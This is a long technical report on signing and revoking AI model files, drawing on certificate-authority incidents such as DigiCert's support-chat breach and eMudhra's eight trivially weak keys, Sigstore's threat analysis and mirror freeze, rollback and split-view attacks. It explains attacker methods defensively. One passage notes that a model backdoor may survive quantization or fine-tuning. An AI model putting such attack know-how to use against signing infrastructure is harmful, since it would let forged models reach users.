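A certificate authority can give an attacker a certificate in someone else's name even if its own keys remain safe. This happened in April 2026 to DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), which draws on the company's incident report. The attacker sent malware disguised as a screenshot to customer support over chat. From an infected computer, the attacker then used a support function that shows a customer's account as the customer sees it. The account pages included setup codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered, and a code was enough to collect the certificate.

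The attacker obtained certificates in the names of real companies, along with working keys. heise's *After malware attack* lists the computer makers Lenovo and Shuttle among the affected customers. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders reported 11 of the 27 after seeing them on malware, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, published on DigiCert's own site, Hanspal (2026) confirmed that the company had wrongly issued a limited number of code-signing certificates and then revoked them.

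DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of finding a problem with it, but finding the problems took longer. According to SecurityWeek, the attack took place on 2 April, and DigiCert found one infected machine the next day and the other on 14 April. The second machine had no working security software, and DigiCert said it was lucky that an outside researcher's report had helped uncover the infection. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reports that the group responsible has used at least 75 certificates since 2024, so it evidently had other ways to get them.

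Verifiers may not be able to check whether an authority has revoked a false certificate. In 2001, Verisign issued certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that the certificates did not include a location for checking revocation, so browsers could not find out whether they had been revoked. Microsoft had to write a software update.

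An old certificate authority may also be unable to revoke certificates. Windows normally requires a revocation to be signed with the key of the certificate that issued the signer's certificate. If that issuing certificate has expired, the authority may already have destroyed the key. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,789 of 9,725 unrevoked abused certificates had an issuer that had expired, lost its own certificate or gone out of business.

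The consequences are worse if the attacker steals the authority's own key, because the attacker can then issue certificates in any name without using the authority's systems. Verifiers must then reject the authority's certificate and every certificate beneath it. If the stolen key belongs to a root, no higher authority can sign the revocation. A company whose users each downloaded its root certificate manually would have to get them all to replace it.

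### Sigstore's components

Keyless signing depends on several services, and Sigstore has analyzed what an attacker could do with each of them. In its example, a signer, Alice, logs in, receives a certificate and signs a file. A user, Bob, checks the certificate, the signature and the logs.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's login account | Sign anything that users trust Alice to sign | Depends on the login provider |
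| The login provider | Sign as any of its users | Sigstore lists no method |
| The certificate authority, Fulcio | Issue a certificate in any name, from any provider | Sigstore's root withdraws trust in the authority |
| The certificate log | Hide certificates, show different users different entries, or block new certificates | Monitors may detect missing or conflicting entries |
| The signature log, Rekor | Make a signature from outside a certificate's validity appear to fall within it, or deny that a genuine signature exists | The root can replace the log's keys, but repairing an altered history is hard |
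| The programs that monitor the logs | Send false alarms, which administrators check by hand | No special measures needed |
| The root of trust | Replace all of Sigstore's services with false ones | Administrators cannot recover without regaining the root |

Some components do more damage when compromised together than separately. An attacker who controls a log and all its monitors can show different entries to different users without raising an alarm. If it is the signature log, this attack could make every earlier timestamp unreliable and force producers to sign everything again. An attacker who controls both the certificate authority and its log can issue false certificates and change the recorded dates of old ones.

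Most of these attacks require breaking into Sigstore or a company such as Google, but an attacker can take over Alice's account with only her login. The damage is limited to what users trust her to sign, though for a well-known model producer that could be every model it has released.

Sigstore protects the root by keeping its keys offline and dividing them among several people. The root can also revoke a service's key from a stated time onwards, so that earlier signatures remain valid. This revocation applies only to the keys of Sigstore's own services, not to a producer's account that someone has taken over.

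### The five routes compared

| Route | What the attacker holds | For how long | Traces | What to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a stored key | A copy of the key | Until verifiers reject it or its certificate expires | Sometimes malware or access records, sometimes none | The key and its certificates |
| Calculating a weak key | The same private key as the owner | As above | None on the owner's systems | The key, and any others from the same faulty program |
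| Misusing a signing service | Signatures, but no key | While the access or flaw lasts | The service's request records, if it keeps them | The false signatures, or the whole certificate if nobody can identify them |
| Taking over an account or build pipeline | The ability to get new short-lived certificates | While the login or token works | Public log entries and build records | The login and tokens, plus the bad artifacts or that identity's signatures from the period |
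| Taking over an issuer or root | Certificates in other people's names | Until verifiers reject the certificates or the issuer | Issuing records, unless the attacker has the issuer's key | The false certificates, or the issuer and everything beneath it |

In the first three columns after the route, "how long" means how long someone can make new signatures. An existing signature can remain valid much longer.

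### Backdating and the unknown compromise time

To keep its older signatures valid after a key is compromised, a producer can announce a *compromise time* T, the earliest moment an attacker could have used the key, and tell verifiers to accept only signatures made before T. An attacker can try to get around this rule by *backdating* a new signature, or giving it a date before T.

Bare-key OMS signatures carry no independent date, so a verifier cannot apply the rule to them. If the producer used a trusted timestamp, the thief would have to control the timestamping service as well as the key to backdate a signature.

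In Sigstore, the signature log supplies the time of signing. An attacker who controlled the log could make an expired certificate look current, but would also need the matching private key, which the signing program normally discards. Sigstore acknowledges that the log's operator could forge times much more easily over short periods than over long ones. Forging a time by even a few minutes could matter when certificates last only minutes.

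Correct timestamps don't help if the producer sets the revocation date, T, too late. Suppose a thief copied a key on 1 March but the producer believes it happened on 20 March. Every signature the thief made in those 19 days has an accurate date and passes the check. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates on timestamped malicious files and found that authorities had set the date too late for 322 (24%). As a result, 2,792 malicious files still had valid signatures.

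Producers often cannot determine when a key was stolen because copying a key leaves no record in it. OpenAI knew when the malicious Axios package ran, but could say only that the package had probably not copied the certificate. In the TanStack attack, the packages' publication times showed when the attacker had used the stolen token. A producer that first learns of a theft from signed malware knows only that the theft happened before the malware was signed.

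The cautious choice is to set T to the day the certificate became valid, or earlier, which invalidates everything it ever signed. Authorities had done this for 941 of the 1,354 certificates. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that DigiCert also dated its revocations to the day of issue. This probably did its customers little harm, because the attacker had collected the certificates before the customers could use them.

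A key compromise is much more disruptive for a producer with years of signed models. If the producer uses bare keys, the only safe option is to reject every signature made with the old key. It can compare its releases with its own archived copies and re-sign the genuine ones. Anyone who already has a genuine model will then need the new signature and public key, even though the model's files have not changed.

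## What a revocation must say, and how it reaches verifiers

A producer that discovers a stolen key has to tell every verifier what to stop trusting. The notice needs to be broad enough to block all of the thief's files but narrow enough that genuine models still load. It also has to reach programs that may have checked a model once, a year ago, and would not otherwise check it again.

### What to withdraw

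A notice can withdraw a key, a certificate, an identity or a single artifact.

Revoking a key covers every certificate that contains it and every signature it made. This is broader than revoking a certificate, because an authority can put the same key into another one. In September 2024 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, introduced a safeguard that refused new certificates for keys it had revoked as compromised. eMudhra's *Key Blocking Mechanism Fails to Validate Historical Public Key Reuse* reports that the safeguard did not account for certificates issued before that date, so an old compromised key could come back in a new certificate.

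Keyless signing leaves no lasting key to revoke, so the revocation notice has to name the identity, such as an email account at a particular login provider, and the period for which verifiers should distrust it.

The narrowest revocation covers a single artifact, which the notice identifies by its hash. Lists of bad hashes work better for signed models than for ordinary malware. Malware can evade the list by changing one byte, which gives the file a new hash, but an altered model would also need a new signature, and an attacker who has lost the key or the account can't make one.

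Verifiers also need to know who issued the notice. If only the stolen key has signed it, they can safely believe that the key is bad, since either the owner or a thief must have sent it. But they can't trust the date, because a thief would pick one late enough to protect the forgeries. The notice therefore needs a signature from a different key. For a certificate, the issuing authority provides that signature. For a bare key, the producer needs a second key, which users must have received in advance.

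### Three models and one stolen key

Suppose a thief copies a producer's bare key on 1 March. The producer finds out on 10 April and, unusually, can establish the date of the theft. It revokes the key with effect from 1 March. The producer had used the key to sign Model A on 12 January and Model B on 20 March. The thief had used it to sign Model C on 25 March and backdated the signature to 3 February.

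| Model | If the producer used trusted timestamps | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A, genuine, signed 12 January | Stays valid | Invalid until the producer re-signs it |
| B, genuine, signed 20 March | Invalid until the producer re-signs it | Invalid until the producer re-signs it |
| C, forged, signed 25 March | Invalid | Invalid |

Both signatures claim a date before March, so without timestamps a verifier cannot tell A from C, and the producer has to invalidate both. Timestamps let the producer keep A valid, provided that verifiers reject any signature from this key that lacks one. Otherwise, the thief can get C accepted by leaving out the timestamp.

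The producer need not obtain the timestamp on the day of signing. A timestamp from late February would still prove that Model A's signature existed before the theft. A producer with years of undated signatures could therefore protect them all today by sending them to a timestamping service, as long as nobody has stolen the key yet.

Jacob, a contributor to a mailing-list discussion of signature checking in January 2026, proposed much the same rule, but would also have the software warn the user when it accepts a signature from a revoked key. Jacob's revocation notice would give the time of the last signature known to predate the compromise, which is safer than an estimate of when the theft happened. In the example, the producer signed nothing between 12 January and 1 March, so it could set the cutoff just after Model A's timestamp without invalidating any more of its own signatures. That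 cutoff would be safe even if the thief had copied the key in February.

Moving the revocation cutoff back suits model producers better than most software companies. A change of a few weeks would invalidate dozens of genuine files from a company that signs several builds a day, but perhaps one from a producer that releases a model every two months.

A theft before 12 January would still leave some forgeries valid. In the same discussion, the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked how to revoke a timestamped signature on malware, and what happens when the owner revokes a key whose signatures already have timestamps. Obenour (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, answered that the timestamping service should sign the public key and the algorithm names along with the signature. Gutmann replied that such services more or less do this already, and that it leaves the other problems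 unsolved. Jacob's cutoff resolves the question about the revoked key. For malware timestamped before the cutoff, the producer has to add the file's hash to the notice.

### Models made from a withdrawn model

By the time a producer withdraws a model, a volunteer may have quantized it, or a company may have fine-tuned it on its own documents. These derived models have different hashes, so blocking the original's hash doesn't affect them. They often have a different signer too, in which case revoking the producer's key doesn't affect them either. Someone has to decide what to do with each one, based on why the producer withdrew the original.

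If the producer withdrew Model B only because a thief also had the key, its weights and any copies made from it are fine. The makers of those copies need at most to update a provenance record to point to the new signature. If Model C has a backdoor, a quantized copy may well contain it too, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove it. If the fault was in Model C's chat template, GGUF copies would probably carry the faulty template inside them, while a fine-tuned model with its own template might be unaffected. A withdrawal over a licence or dangerous capabilities raises questions that checking a hash cannot settle.

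To make these decisions, people need the hash of each withdrawn artifact, a reason, and a record that links the descendant to its source, not just a notice listing the revoked key. A name such as "Model B, 4-bit" is not enough to identify an artifact, because a thief can give a forged release the same name as a genuine one.

Sharif's internet-standards draft, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), does include this link, because it records a quantized file's hash alongside its source's. A verifier could use the link to check whether the source's producer has withdrawn it, and then do the same for that model's own parent. The draft doesn't require this check or specify what a verifier should do if the source turns out to be bad. The check also works only for copies whose makers chose to create the record.

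A revocation gives verifiers information but doesn't delete existing copies of a model, so it has no effect on someone who never checks for it. For example, a person who downloaded Model C in March and opens it in PyTorch, which doesn't check signatures, can still run it in December even if every official source withdrew it in April.

### Downloaded lists and live queries

The oldest way to deliver revocations is the certificate revocation list (CRL). An authority publishes a signed file containing the serial number of each certificate it has revoked, the revocation date and usually a reason. The file also gives the time by which the next list should appear. Verifiers download the current list from an address in the certificate and can reuse it until that time, so they may miss a new revocation until the old list expires.

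A verifier can rely on a CRL only if the CRL's signature is valid. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published lists for six new authorities that it had signed with the wrong keys, according to eMudhra's *Invalid CRL signatures* (2025). Another authority, Sectigo, sent a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's email filter quarantined it. eMudhra saw a second message two days later and published corrected lists on 6 June, almost eight days after the error. During that time, a verifier that ignored lists it couldn't check would have missed any revocations, while one that failed closed would have rejected every certificate from the six authorities. The authorities had not yet issued any certificates, so the mistake appeared harmless.

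With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier sends the authority the serial number of one certificate and gets a signed response with its revocation status. This avoids downloading long lists and can give fresher information, but authorities and browsers have been abandoning it. Each query shows the authority which website a particular person is visiting, and it slows the connection. The authority also has to run a service that can answer every visitor to every site it has certified. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025.

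OCSP also gave less protection than it appeared to. Certificate authorities' servers sometimes failed, so browsers usually accepted a certificate when they got no answer. Website certificates are meant to stop attackers who can intercept traffic, but those attackers could also block the OCSP query, and the browser would then usually accept a revoked certificate.

Live queries for models would have similar drawbacks. The issuer would learn which models a company was loading and when, and a thousand servers restarting together would all depend on its reply. The delay would matter less, though, because loading a large model already takes minutes.

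### Lists that the software maker delivers

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to their users. In March 2011, this meant releasing a new version of the browser. Mozilla's *Update to HTTPS certificate blacklist* (2011) announced three releases, two of them for Firefox, that blocked several invalid certificates. People who didn't install the new versions stayed exposed. In 2015, Mozilla introduced OneCRL, a list of revoked authorities that Firefox fetches in the background. Chrome has a similar list called CRLSet. Neither list requires users to update or restart the browser.

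The alternative is to compile a deny list into the software, as Mozilla did in 2011. This needs no separate delivery service and cannot fail because of a network error. But the list changes only when the program is updated, and many programs on servers go months without an update. In October 2026, browser makers and software developers had to block the same stolen keys within days of each other, so their responses can be compared directly.

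### The eMudhra keys

On 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated the private keys for 16 new certificate authorities at a key ceremony, a formal procedure in which staff create important keys under supervision. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) summarises the company's later account of what went wrong.

The company generated the keys inside hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that use a private key without revealing it, and planned to move them to HSMs from a different manufacturer. Because HSMs have limited support for exchanging keys, its staff wrote a Python script to encrypt each key for transport and then decrypt it, and tested the script that day. After this test, the script read each private key into the computer's memory and rebuilt the key from what it had read. For eight of the keys, one line of the script kept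 only the first byte.

These eight were ECDSA keys on the curve P-384. A private key of this kind is a whole number d, normally around 384 bits long. The public key is

Q = d · G,

where G is a fixed, published point on the curve and the multiplication means adding G to itself d times. When d is large, nobody knows a practical way to work back from Q to d. But one byte allows only 255 usable values. Anyone could calculate all 255 public keys and see which one matched the certificate.

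Helme (2026) did this for all eight in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. The private keys included the numbers 4, 56 and 115. The Hacker News repeated the exercise and found that the largest key was 237.

The rebuilt keys were weak but had almost the same labels as the originals, and the company put them into the certificates. It never compared them with the original keys. The weak keys produced valid signatures, so automated checks of the certificates found nothing wrong, and neither did two audits.

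The same fault caused the invalid CRLs of May 2025, but the company missed it at the time. It had signed the lists with keys that did not match the certificates, and it fixed this by signing them again with the matching keys, which were the weak ones. From then on, anyone who worked out a key could have forged revocation lists as well as certificates.

The certificates had been public for about 18 months when someone noticed, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. Hanno had nearly found the key earlier, as he describes in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026). He develops badkeys, a tool that searches for insecure public keys. In November 2025, a user suggested adding a check for very small private keys, and Hanno wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16, including eMudhra's 4. He was also regularly scanning a collection that included eMudhra's certificates,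 but had not yet added the new keys to the scan.

On 17 October 2026, a researcher known only as Wayne reported the problem to the browser makers. To prove it, Wayne used all eight private keys in turn to sign a short note that began "We have a problem here".

### How quickly each verifier stopped trusting the keys

The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) gives the browsers' response times. Chrome's team received the report at 18:05 UTC and had a block in place at 19:45, 1 hour and 40 minutes later. Mozilla received its report at 20:06 and finished at 22:59, 2 hours and 53 minutes later. Each end time is when the company had sent out its block, so a laptop that was switched off that evening would have received it later.

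Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, set up a website to track the rest. The later dates in this table come mainly from Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*:

| Who acted | When | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October, 19:45 UTC | The browser fetched the list by itself |
| Firefox | 17 October, 22:59 UTC | The browser fetched the list by itself |
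| eMudhra, revoking its own certificates | 18 October | Verifiers had to check for revocation |
| Apple | 19 October | Devices received the block, but the built-in curl program ignored it |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Systems received the block |
| Go, a programming language | 20 October | Developers had to rebuild each program, and users had to install it |
| Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers | Still preparing a fix when Jackson listed it | Users had to wait, then update |

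The comparison is a little unfair to the slower projects. Jackson's site gives 19 October as the date of disclosure to other software maintainers, so Go's developers may have needed only about a day. The larger delay came afterwards. The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) explains that Go's block consists of eight hashes compiled into its standard library. A program built on 19 October will keep trusting the keys until someone rebuilds it with the new release and installs the result. Some projects did this the same day. For others it may take years, and nobody has measured how many have yet to do so.

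Python programs have a similar problem. Many of them, including tools for downloading models, take their list of trusted authorities from the certifi package. Its maintainers released a fixed version dated 19 October, but each Python installation keeps its own copy until someone updates it. An attacker with one of the keys could impersonate a model hub to a program using an outdated copy. Checking the model's signature against the producer's own key would still reveal an altered file.

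Each of the eight public keys also had a second certificate, which Sectigo had issued so that older software would trust the key, a practice called cross-signing. A CRL identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so eMudhra's list could not cover Sectigo's certificates. Chrome and Go instead blocked the hash of each public key, which is the same in both certificates. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) confirms that this protected users against all certificates sharing those keys.

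In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson advised maintainers who could not block individual keys to consider a cruder measure, removing the root certificates above the stolen keys. Mozilla removed one of these roots from the list it supplies to other software, although it knew that some legitimate websites would stop working for users of that software until the sites got new certificates. Jackson added that no change was needed for software that reliably checks revocation and fails closed when it can't get an answer. eMudhra had already revoked the certificates, so such software was rejecting them.

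There is no sign that anyone misused the keys against websites. eMudhra says the affected authorities had not issued any publicly trusted certificates to customers. Chrome's team also found no website certificates from them in the public logs, and Chrome rejects website certificates that don't appear there. But two of the eight keys belonged to code-signing authorities, which Chrome had no need to block because browsers don't accept their certificates for websites. Code-signing certificates don't have to appear in public logs, so the search doesn't rule out that someone used those two keys to issue certificates for signing software or models.

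### The eight authorities that followed

Half of the authorities from the April ceremony used RSA keys. On 19 October, eMudhra wrote that these keys had taken a different path through the script and were unaffected. In early November, it acknowledged that the script had also read them into the computer's memory. The keys were full length and worked correctly, but the company couldn't show that it had handled them according to its own rules, so it revoked all eight authorities. Its list includes 195 certificates issued by those authorities.

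The company gave "cessationOfOperation" as the reason for these revocations, though for the first eight it had used the code for a compromised authority. Participants in Mozilla's public discussion asked why it hadn't chosen "keyCompromise" again. A browser rejects the certificate whichever reason is given, but the reason could matter to a verifier of signed files. Earlier signatures are in doubt if an authority's key may have leaked, but not if the authority has merely closed. A verifier that made this distinction would keep accepting signatures timestamped before the revocation, even though an attacker might have had the key since April 2025.

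By then the browser makers had lost patience. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program said that eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about its key handling. Chrome had already removed one of the company's roots. For the other, it planned to reject website certificates whose earliest log timestamp falls after a set date, so existing customers could keep theirs. This is the cutoff rule from the three-model example, with the time taken from the log. Microsoft also stopped trusting eMudhra in November, and eMudhra announced that it would leave the website certificate business.

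For a Chrome user, the exposure window lasted about 18 months, and delivering the revocation took up the last 100 minutes, so a faster channel would have made almost no difference. Comparing each new certificate with the key generated at the ceremony would have prevented the problem.

### Verifiers that skip the check

Go's standard library does no revocation checking, and its documentation includes a warning about this. The library also doesn't read the lists that browsers use, so developers who want the check have to add it. Kubernetes and Sigstore's cosign tool are both Go programs, so the gap matters on the servers where companies are most likely to verify models automatically.

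Two programs on the same computer can treat the same certificate differently. macOS blocked the eMudhra certificates, but its bundled copy of curl reads trusted roots from a separate file and doesn't check revocation. Apple had not updated that file when Jackson published a workaround, so a script that downloaded a model with curl would have accepted a certificate that Safari rejected.

The Notary Project makes tools for signing container images. Its library could obtain a trusted timestamp for a new signature but didn't check whether the timestamping service's own certificate had been revoked, so a thief with that service's key could backdate signatures. According to the package history that Ubuntu publishes, the fix for this flaw, CVE-2024-56138, added a check of the service's whole certificate chain. Debian's maintainers shipped the fix in an experimental package in May 2025.

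The Notary developers wrote a test to confirm that the library rejects a revoked timestamping certificate. The test needs internet access, so Debian's maintainers changed it to skip whenever the library reports an error. The library also reports an error when it rejects a revoked certificate, so Debian's version of the test can't fail, whether or not the check works.

The model-signing library's certificate mode has a similar gap, since its documentation describes no way to supply a CRL and no query to the issuer. If a company that signs models under its own certificate authority revoked a stolen certificate within minutes and published a correct list, verifiers that relied on the documented command alone would still accept models the thief signed. Until the library offers a revocation check, the company has to write its own, such as a script that compares the signer's certificate with the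 current list before running the verification command.

### Policy edits and hash blocklists

A company that controls its own verifier can change the verifier's rules directly instead of going through the public channels. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* explains how to do this after an attacker takes over an account used for keyless signing. In its example, a company runs container images on Amazon's cloud, and a small program checks that one of two approved developers has signed each image before it starts. An attacker has just used one developer's account to sign and deploy a malicious image.

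1. The company removes the developer from the approved list and redeploys the checking program. It also cancels the account's other access and takes the bad image out of its registry.
2. It replaces images that are already running, because the new rule applies only when an image starts. The safest method is to rebuild everything, but any image that only the compromised account had signed will fail the check until another developer signs it.
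3. It searches Sigstore's public log for everything the account has signed. The real owner can help identify which signatures are false and so when the attack began.

If only one image is bad, the company can leave the developer approved and add the image's hash to a blocklist. The program checks this list before it checks any signatures.

Sigstore says the company can approve the account again once the developer has recovered it. Unlike a stolen key, the account doesn't have to be replaced. But the attacker's old signatures would then pass again, so the company should first add every false signature it found in the log to the blocklist.

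This last precaution isn't possible when a bare key is stolen, because the thief can sign files offline without leaving a record, so nobody can list them all. The company has to stop trusting the key and can then approve its genuine files again by their hashes.

Sigstore calls it a myth that its system makes revocation harder. Within one company this seems right, since one edit to one program takes effect everywhere. The playbook acknowledges that this setting helps a lot, because the company can reliably update its verifier and so doesn't have to deal with long lists or offline checks. A producer of public models doesn't control its users' verifiers. If 10,000 organisations each approve its identity in their own policies, 10,000 administrators have to hear about the compromise and make the edit, and the playbook offers no way to reach them. The procedure would suit a company that loads models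 through a single admission check, like the Kubernetes add-on for model signatures, because the company could block a model by its root hash in the same way as an image.

### Certificates too short-lived to revoke

Sigstore also tries to avoid revocation. In its documentation for Fulcio, its certificate authority, Sigstore objects that revocation "doesn't scale well" and that producers with long-lived certificates must re-sign all their artifacts before the certificates expire. Fulcio's certificates expire within minutes, so a certificate would already be useless for new signatures by the time anyone could publish a revocation and a verifier could fetch it.

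Short-lived certificates nearly solve the problem for websites, because the browser checks the certificate at each new connection and rejects it once it has expired. A model signature stays valid after its certificate expires, even if an attacker made it through a hijacked account. Artifacts therefore still need to be revoked, even though short-lived certificates don't. Even if the owner finds every false signature in the log, someone still has to send the artifacts' hashes to every verifier.

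### A revocation clause written for AI models

Unusually, Sharif's draft includes a revocation procedure specifically for AI. It uses three levels of keys. A provider's root key lasts for years and signs model-signing keys, which last for months and sign weights and deployments. Inference keys last for days or weeks and sign each model answer so customers can check which model produced it.

The revocation clause covers only inference keys. The provider removes a compromised key from the list of current keys on its website and publishes a signed revocation notice at another address. Customers must reject an answer if its key is not on the list. This design is sound for live answers, because customers stop accepting a compromised key when they next fetch the list. However, the draft sets no limit on how long a customer may reuse an old copy.

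The procedure works less well for older answers. The draft does not define a compromise time for the revocation notice, so removing a key invalidates everything it ever signed, including answers from before the theft. Providers also remove keys routinely, after a recommended grace period of 30 days, so a missing key may have been stolen or retired. The notice could distinguish the two, but neither of the draft's verification procedures includes a step for fetching it. The procedure for regulatory audits begins with the check for live answers, which recommends accepting only timestamps within 300 seconds, so an auditor who followed it literally would reject every answer from the previous month.

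The clause doesn't apply to model-signing keys or the root. If a thief copied a model-signing key and signed altered weights, the full verification procedure would accept the signature. The draft defines no way for the provider to withdraw the key or block the weights by their hash. To cover the three-model example, it would need a notice for model-signing keys that gives the compromise time and lists the bad hashes, and a step that requires verifiers to read that notice. Sharif submitted the draft on 31 March 2026, and it expired on 2 October.

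## How mirrors that disagree leave revoked models usable

A customer's server may still load a forged model two weeks after the producer publishes a correct revocation notice listing the stolen key, the compromise time and the hash of every known forgery. Servers often read notices from a mirror instead of the producer's site. One mirror may have copied the site an hour ago and another yesterday, so the same model can fail the check on one server and pass it on another.

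### Adding up the delays

The exposure window, which starts at the compromise, is the sum of six delays:

E = detection + decision + publication + mirror + cache + check

Detection ends when somebody notices the compromise. The decision stage ends when the producer or certificate authority agrees to revoke, and publication ends when the signed notice is on the origin's server. A mirror then has to copy the notice, the customer's cache has to fetch it from the mirror, and the verifier has to check the model again.

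The last three delays follow from schedules. Suppose a company's servers read notices from a shared local cache that refreshes every 12 hours. They check a model only when they load it, and they restart every two weeks (336 hours). In the worst case, the notice arrives just after each scheduled step and waits a full interval for that step to run again.

| Mirror syncs every | Notice reaches the cache, worst case | Server acts on it, worst case | Notice reaches the cache, average | Server acts on it, average |
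|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 h | 349 h | 6.5 h | 174.5 h |
| 6 hours | 18 h | 354 h | 9 h | 177 h |
| 24 hours | 36 h | 372 h | 18 h | 186 h |

The averages count each step as half its interval, which is right if the notice arrives at a random point in each cycle and the schedules are unrelated. Real schedules can be less favourable. If a mirror syncs at midnight and the cache refreshes at 11:00 and 23:00, the cache always gets the notice 11 hours after the mirror, not 6. Some mirrors also copy from other mirrors, and with two daily mirrors in a row, the notice could take 60 hours to reach the cache.

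The averages also describe a single server. If ten servers restart at unrelated times, the last one restarts, on average, about 305 hours after the notice reaches the cache.

Most of the worst-case delay comes from waiting for the restart. Switching from a daily mirror to an hourly one only cuts it from 372 hours to 349. If the servers kept the daily mirror but checked the cache every hour, it would fall to 37 hours. They would not have to reread the weights for each check, because they could compare the notice with the signer and hashes they recorded when they loaded the model.

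### How long revocations take to appear

The earlier delays can be much longer, judging by Windows software. For *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) downloaded 215 revocation lists for code-signing certificates every day from April to September 2017. They needed daily copies because a list gives the date from which a revocation takes effect, not the date the authority published it. For 254 certificates that had signed malware, they measured the time between the malware's first detection and the publication of the revocation.

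The median revocation delay was 38 days, the mean was 171 days, and the longest was 1,553 days, more than four years. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them. The measured delay also includes any time before that alert, so slow reporting may explain much of it. The sample contains only certificates that an authority eventually revoked.

In newer data, with malware samples collected up to 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that certificate authorities had revoked only 2,072 of 11,797 certificates used to sign malware (18%). The exposure window was still open for the rest.

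Kim's median of 38 days (912 hours) is more than twice the worst total in the table. A model producer that revokes its own key doesn't have to convince an outside authority, so it may act faster. But it may have reasons to wait, as OpenAI did when it scheduled a revocation four weeks ahead to keep its genuine Mac apps working. Delays in mirrors and caches matter most when the decision to revoke is quick, as with the eMudhra keys, which Chrome blocked within two hours of the report.

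Official sources can disagree even without a mirror. Kim and colleagues found 19 certificates that an authority's list showed as revoked while its live query service reported them as valid. Authorities had also removed 278 revoked certificates from their lists, in some cases because the certificates had expired. Because timestamped signatures outlast their certificates, removing an expired certificate from a list can make signed malware valid again, and an exact mirror of the list would repeat the error.

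### Telling a slow mirror from an attack

A verifier that receives an old revocation list cannot tell from the list alone whether the mirror is slow or hostile. In the traces below, a producer's list 7 is out of date. List 8, published on Monday at 09:00, revokes a stolen key.

| Situation | Trace |
|---|---|
| Innocent lag | Monday 10:00: the mirror serves list 7. 15:00: the mirror syncs. 16:00: the verifier gets list 8. |
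| Freeze attack | Monday, Tuesday and every day after: the mirror serves list 7. The verifier never gets list 8. |
| Rollback attack | Tuesday: the verifier gets list 8 and blocks the key. Thursday: the mirror serves list 7. The verifier replaces its copy and accepts the key again. |
| Mix-and-match attack | The producer lists revoked keys and bad hashes in separate signed files, and updates both on Monday. Tuesday: the mirror serves the new key list with the old hash list. The verifier accepts a forgery timestamped before the key's cutoff date, which only the new hash list would block. |
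| Split-view attack | Tuesday 10:00: the mirror serves list 8 to the producer's monitoring program. 10:01: it serves list 7 to a customer's server. |

In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps serving old but validly signed metadata so that the verifier never receives an update. At first this looks the same as lag, but it can continue indefinitely unless the metadata has an expiry date.

In a *rollback attack*, the attacker gets a verifier to accept an older version of the revocation list than one it has already seen. A verifier that records the newest list it has accepted can refuse the older one. It should not treat the older list as proof that the mirror is malicious, though, because a verifier can also receive an older list after a newer one when it switches from a fast mirror to a slow one.

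A *mix-and-match attack* combines validly signed files that were never current at the same time. A signed manifest prevents this within a model release, but not between revocation lists that the producer signs separately. The same mixture can happen by accident if a verifier downloads the lists while a mirror is still copying them.

In a *split view*, different verifiers receive different versions of what should be one shared list. The customer's server in the trace cannot detect this by itself, because the list it receives is consistent and correctly signed. To detect it, someone has to compare the lists that different verifiers received.

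### The 2008 study of Linux mirrors

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. All ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks. Three checked no signatures, so a mirror could send them any program. Even the three that verified a signature on the repository's main index did not check whether a newly downloaded index was older than the last one. The project's website, *Attacks on Package Managers*, gives the example of a mirror that keeps a computer on an insecure version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by answering every request with an old signed file list.

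The researchers tested how hard it was to become a mirror by inventing a company called Lockdown Hosting, with its own website and a fictitious administrator. They rented a server for $200 a month and offered it to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu. All five accepted it as an official mirror. Military and government computers were among those that connected to the mirror.

The researchers recorded 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and, without attacking anyone, estimated how many computers they could have compromised, assuming that an attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions chosen at random. The estimate was about 900 computers if the package manager let a mirror mix old versions from different dates, and under 500 if the mirror had to present files that had all been current at the same time. It was zero with a signed index and protection against both rollback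 and freezing. The estimates were far higher for package managers with weaker signatures or none. Overall, the study estimated that an attacker could compromise 150 to 1,500 computers a week with a server costing $50 a week.

The estimates for outdated packages are upper limits because the log did not distinguish new installations from updates. Most package managers would not replace an installed program with an older version, so those attacks worked only on new installations. A real attacker, however, would probably have looked for flaws in popular packages instead of choosing at random.

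The researchers gave Stork, a package manager they maintained, a signed index with an expiry date, which added 2 to 5% overhead. Developers at Gentoo and openSUSE began working on fixes, and the other large distributions discussed the recommendations with the researchers. Samuel and Cappos reported in *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (February 2009) that most major package managers had begun to address the problems, but that some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users.

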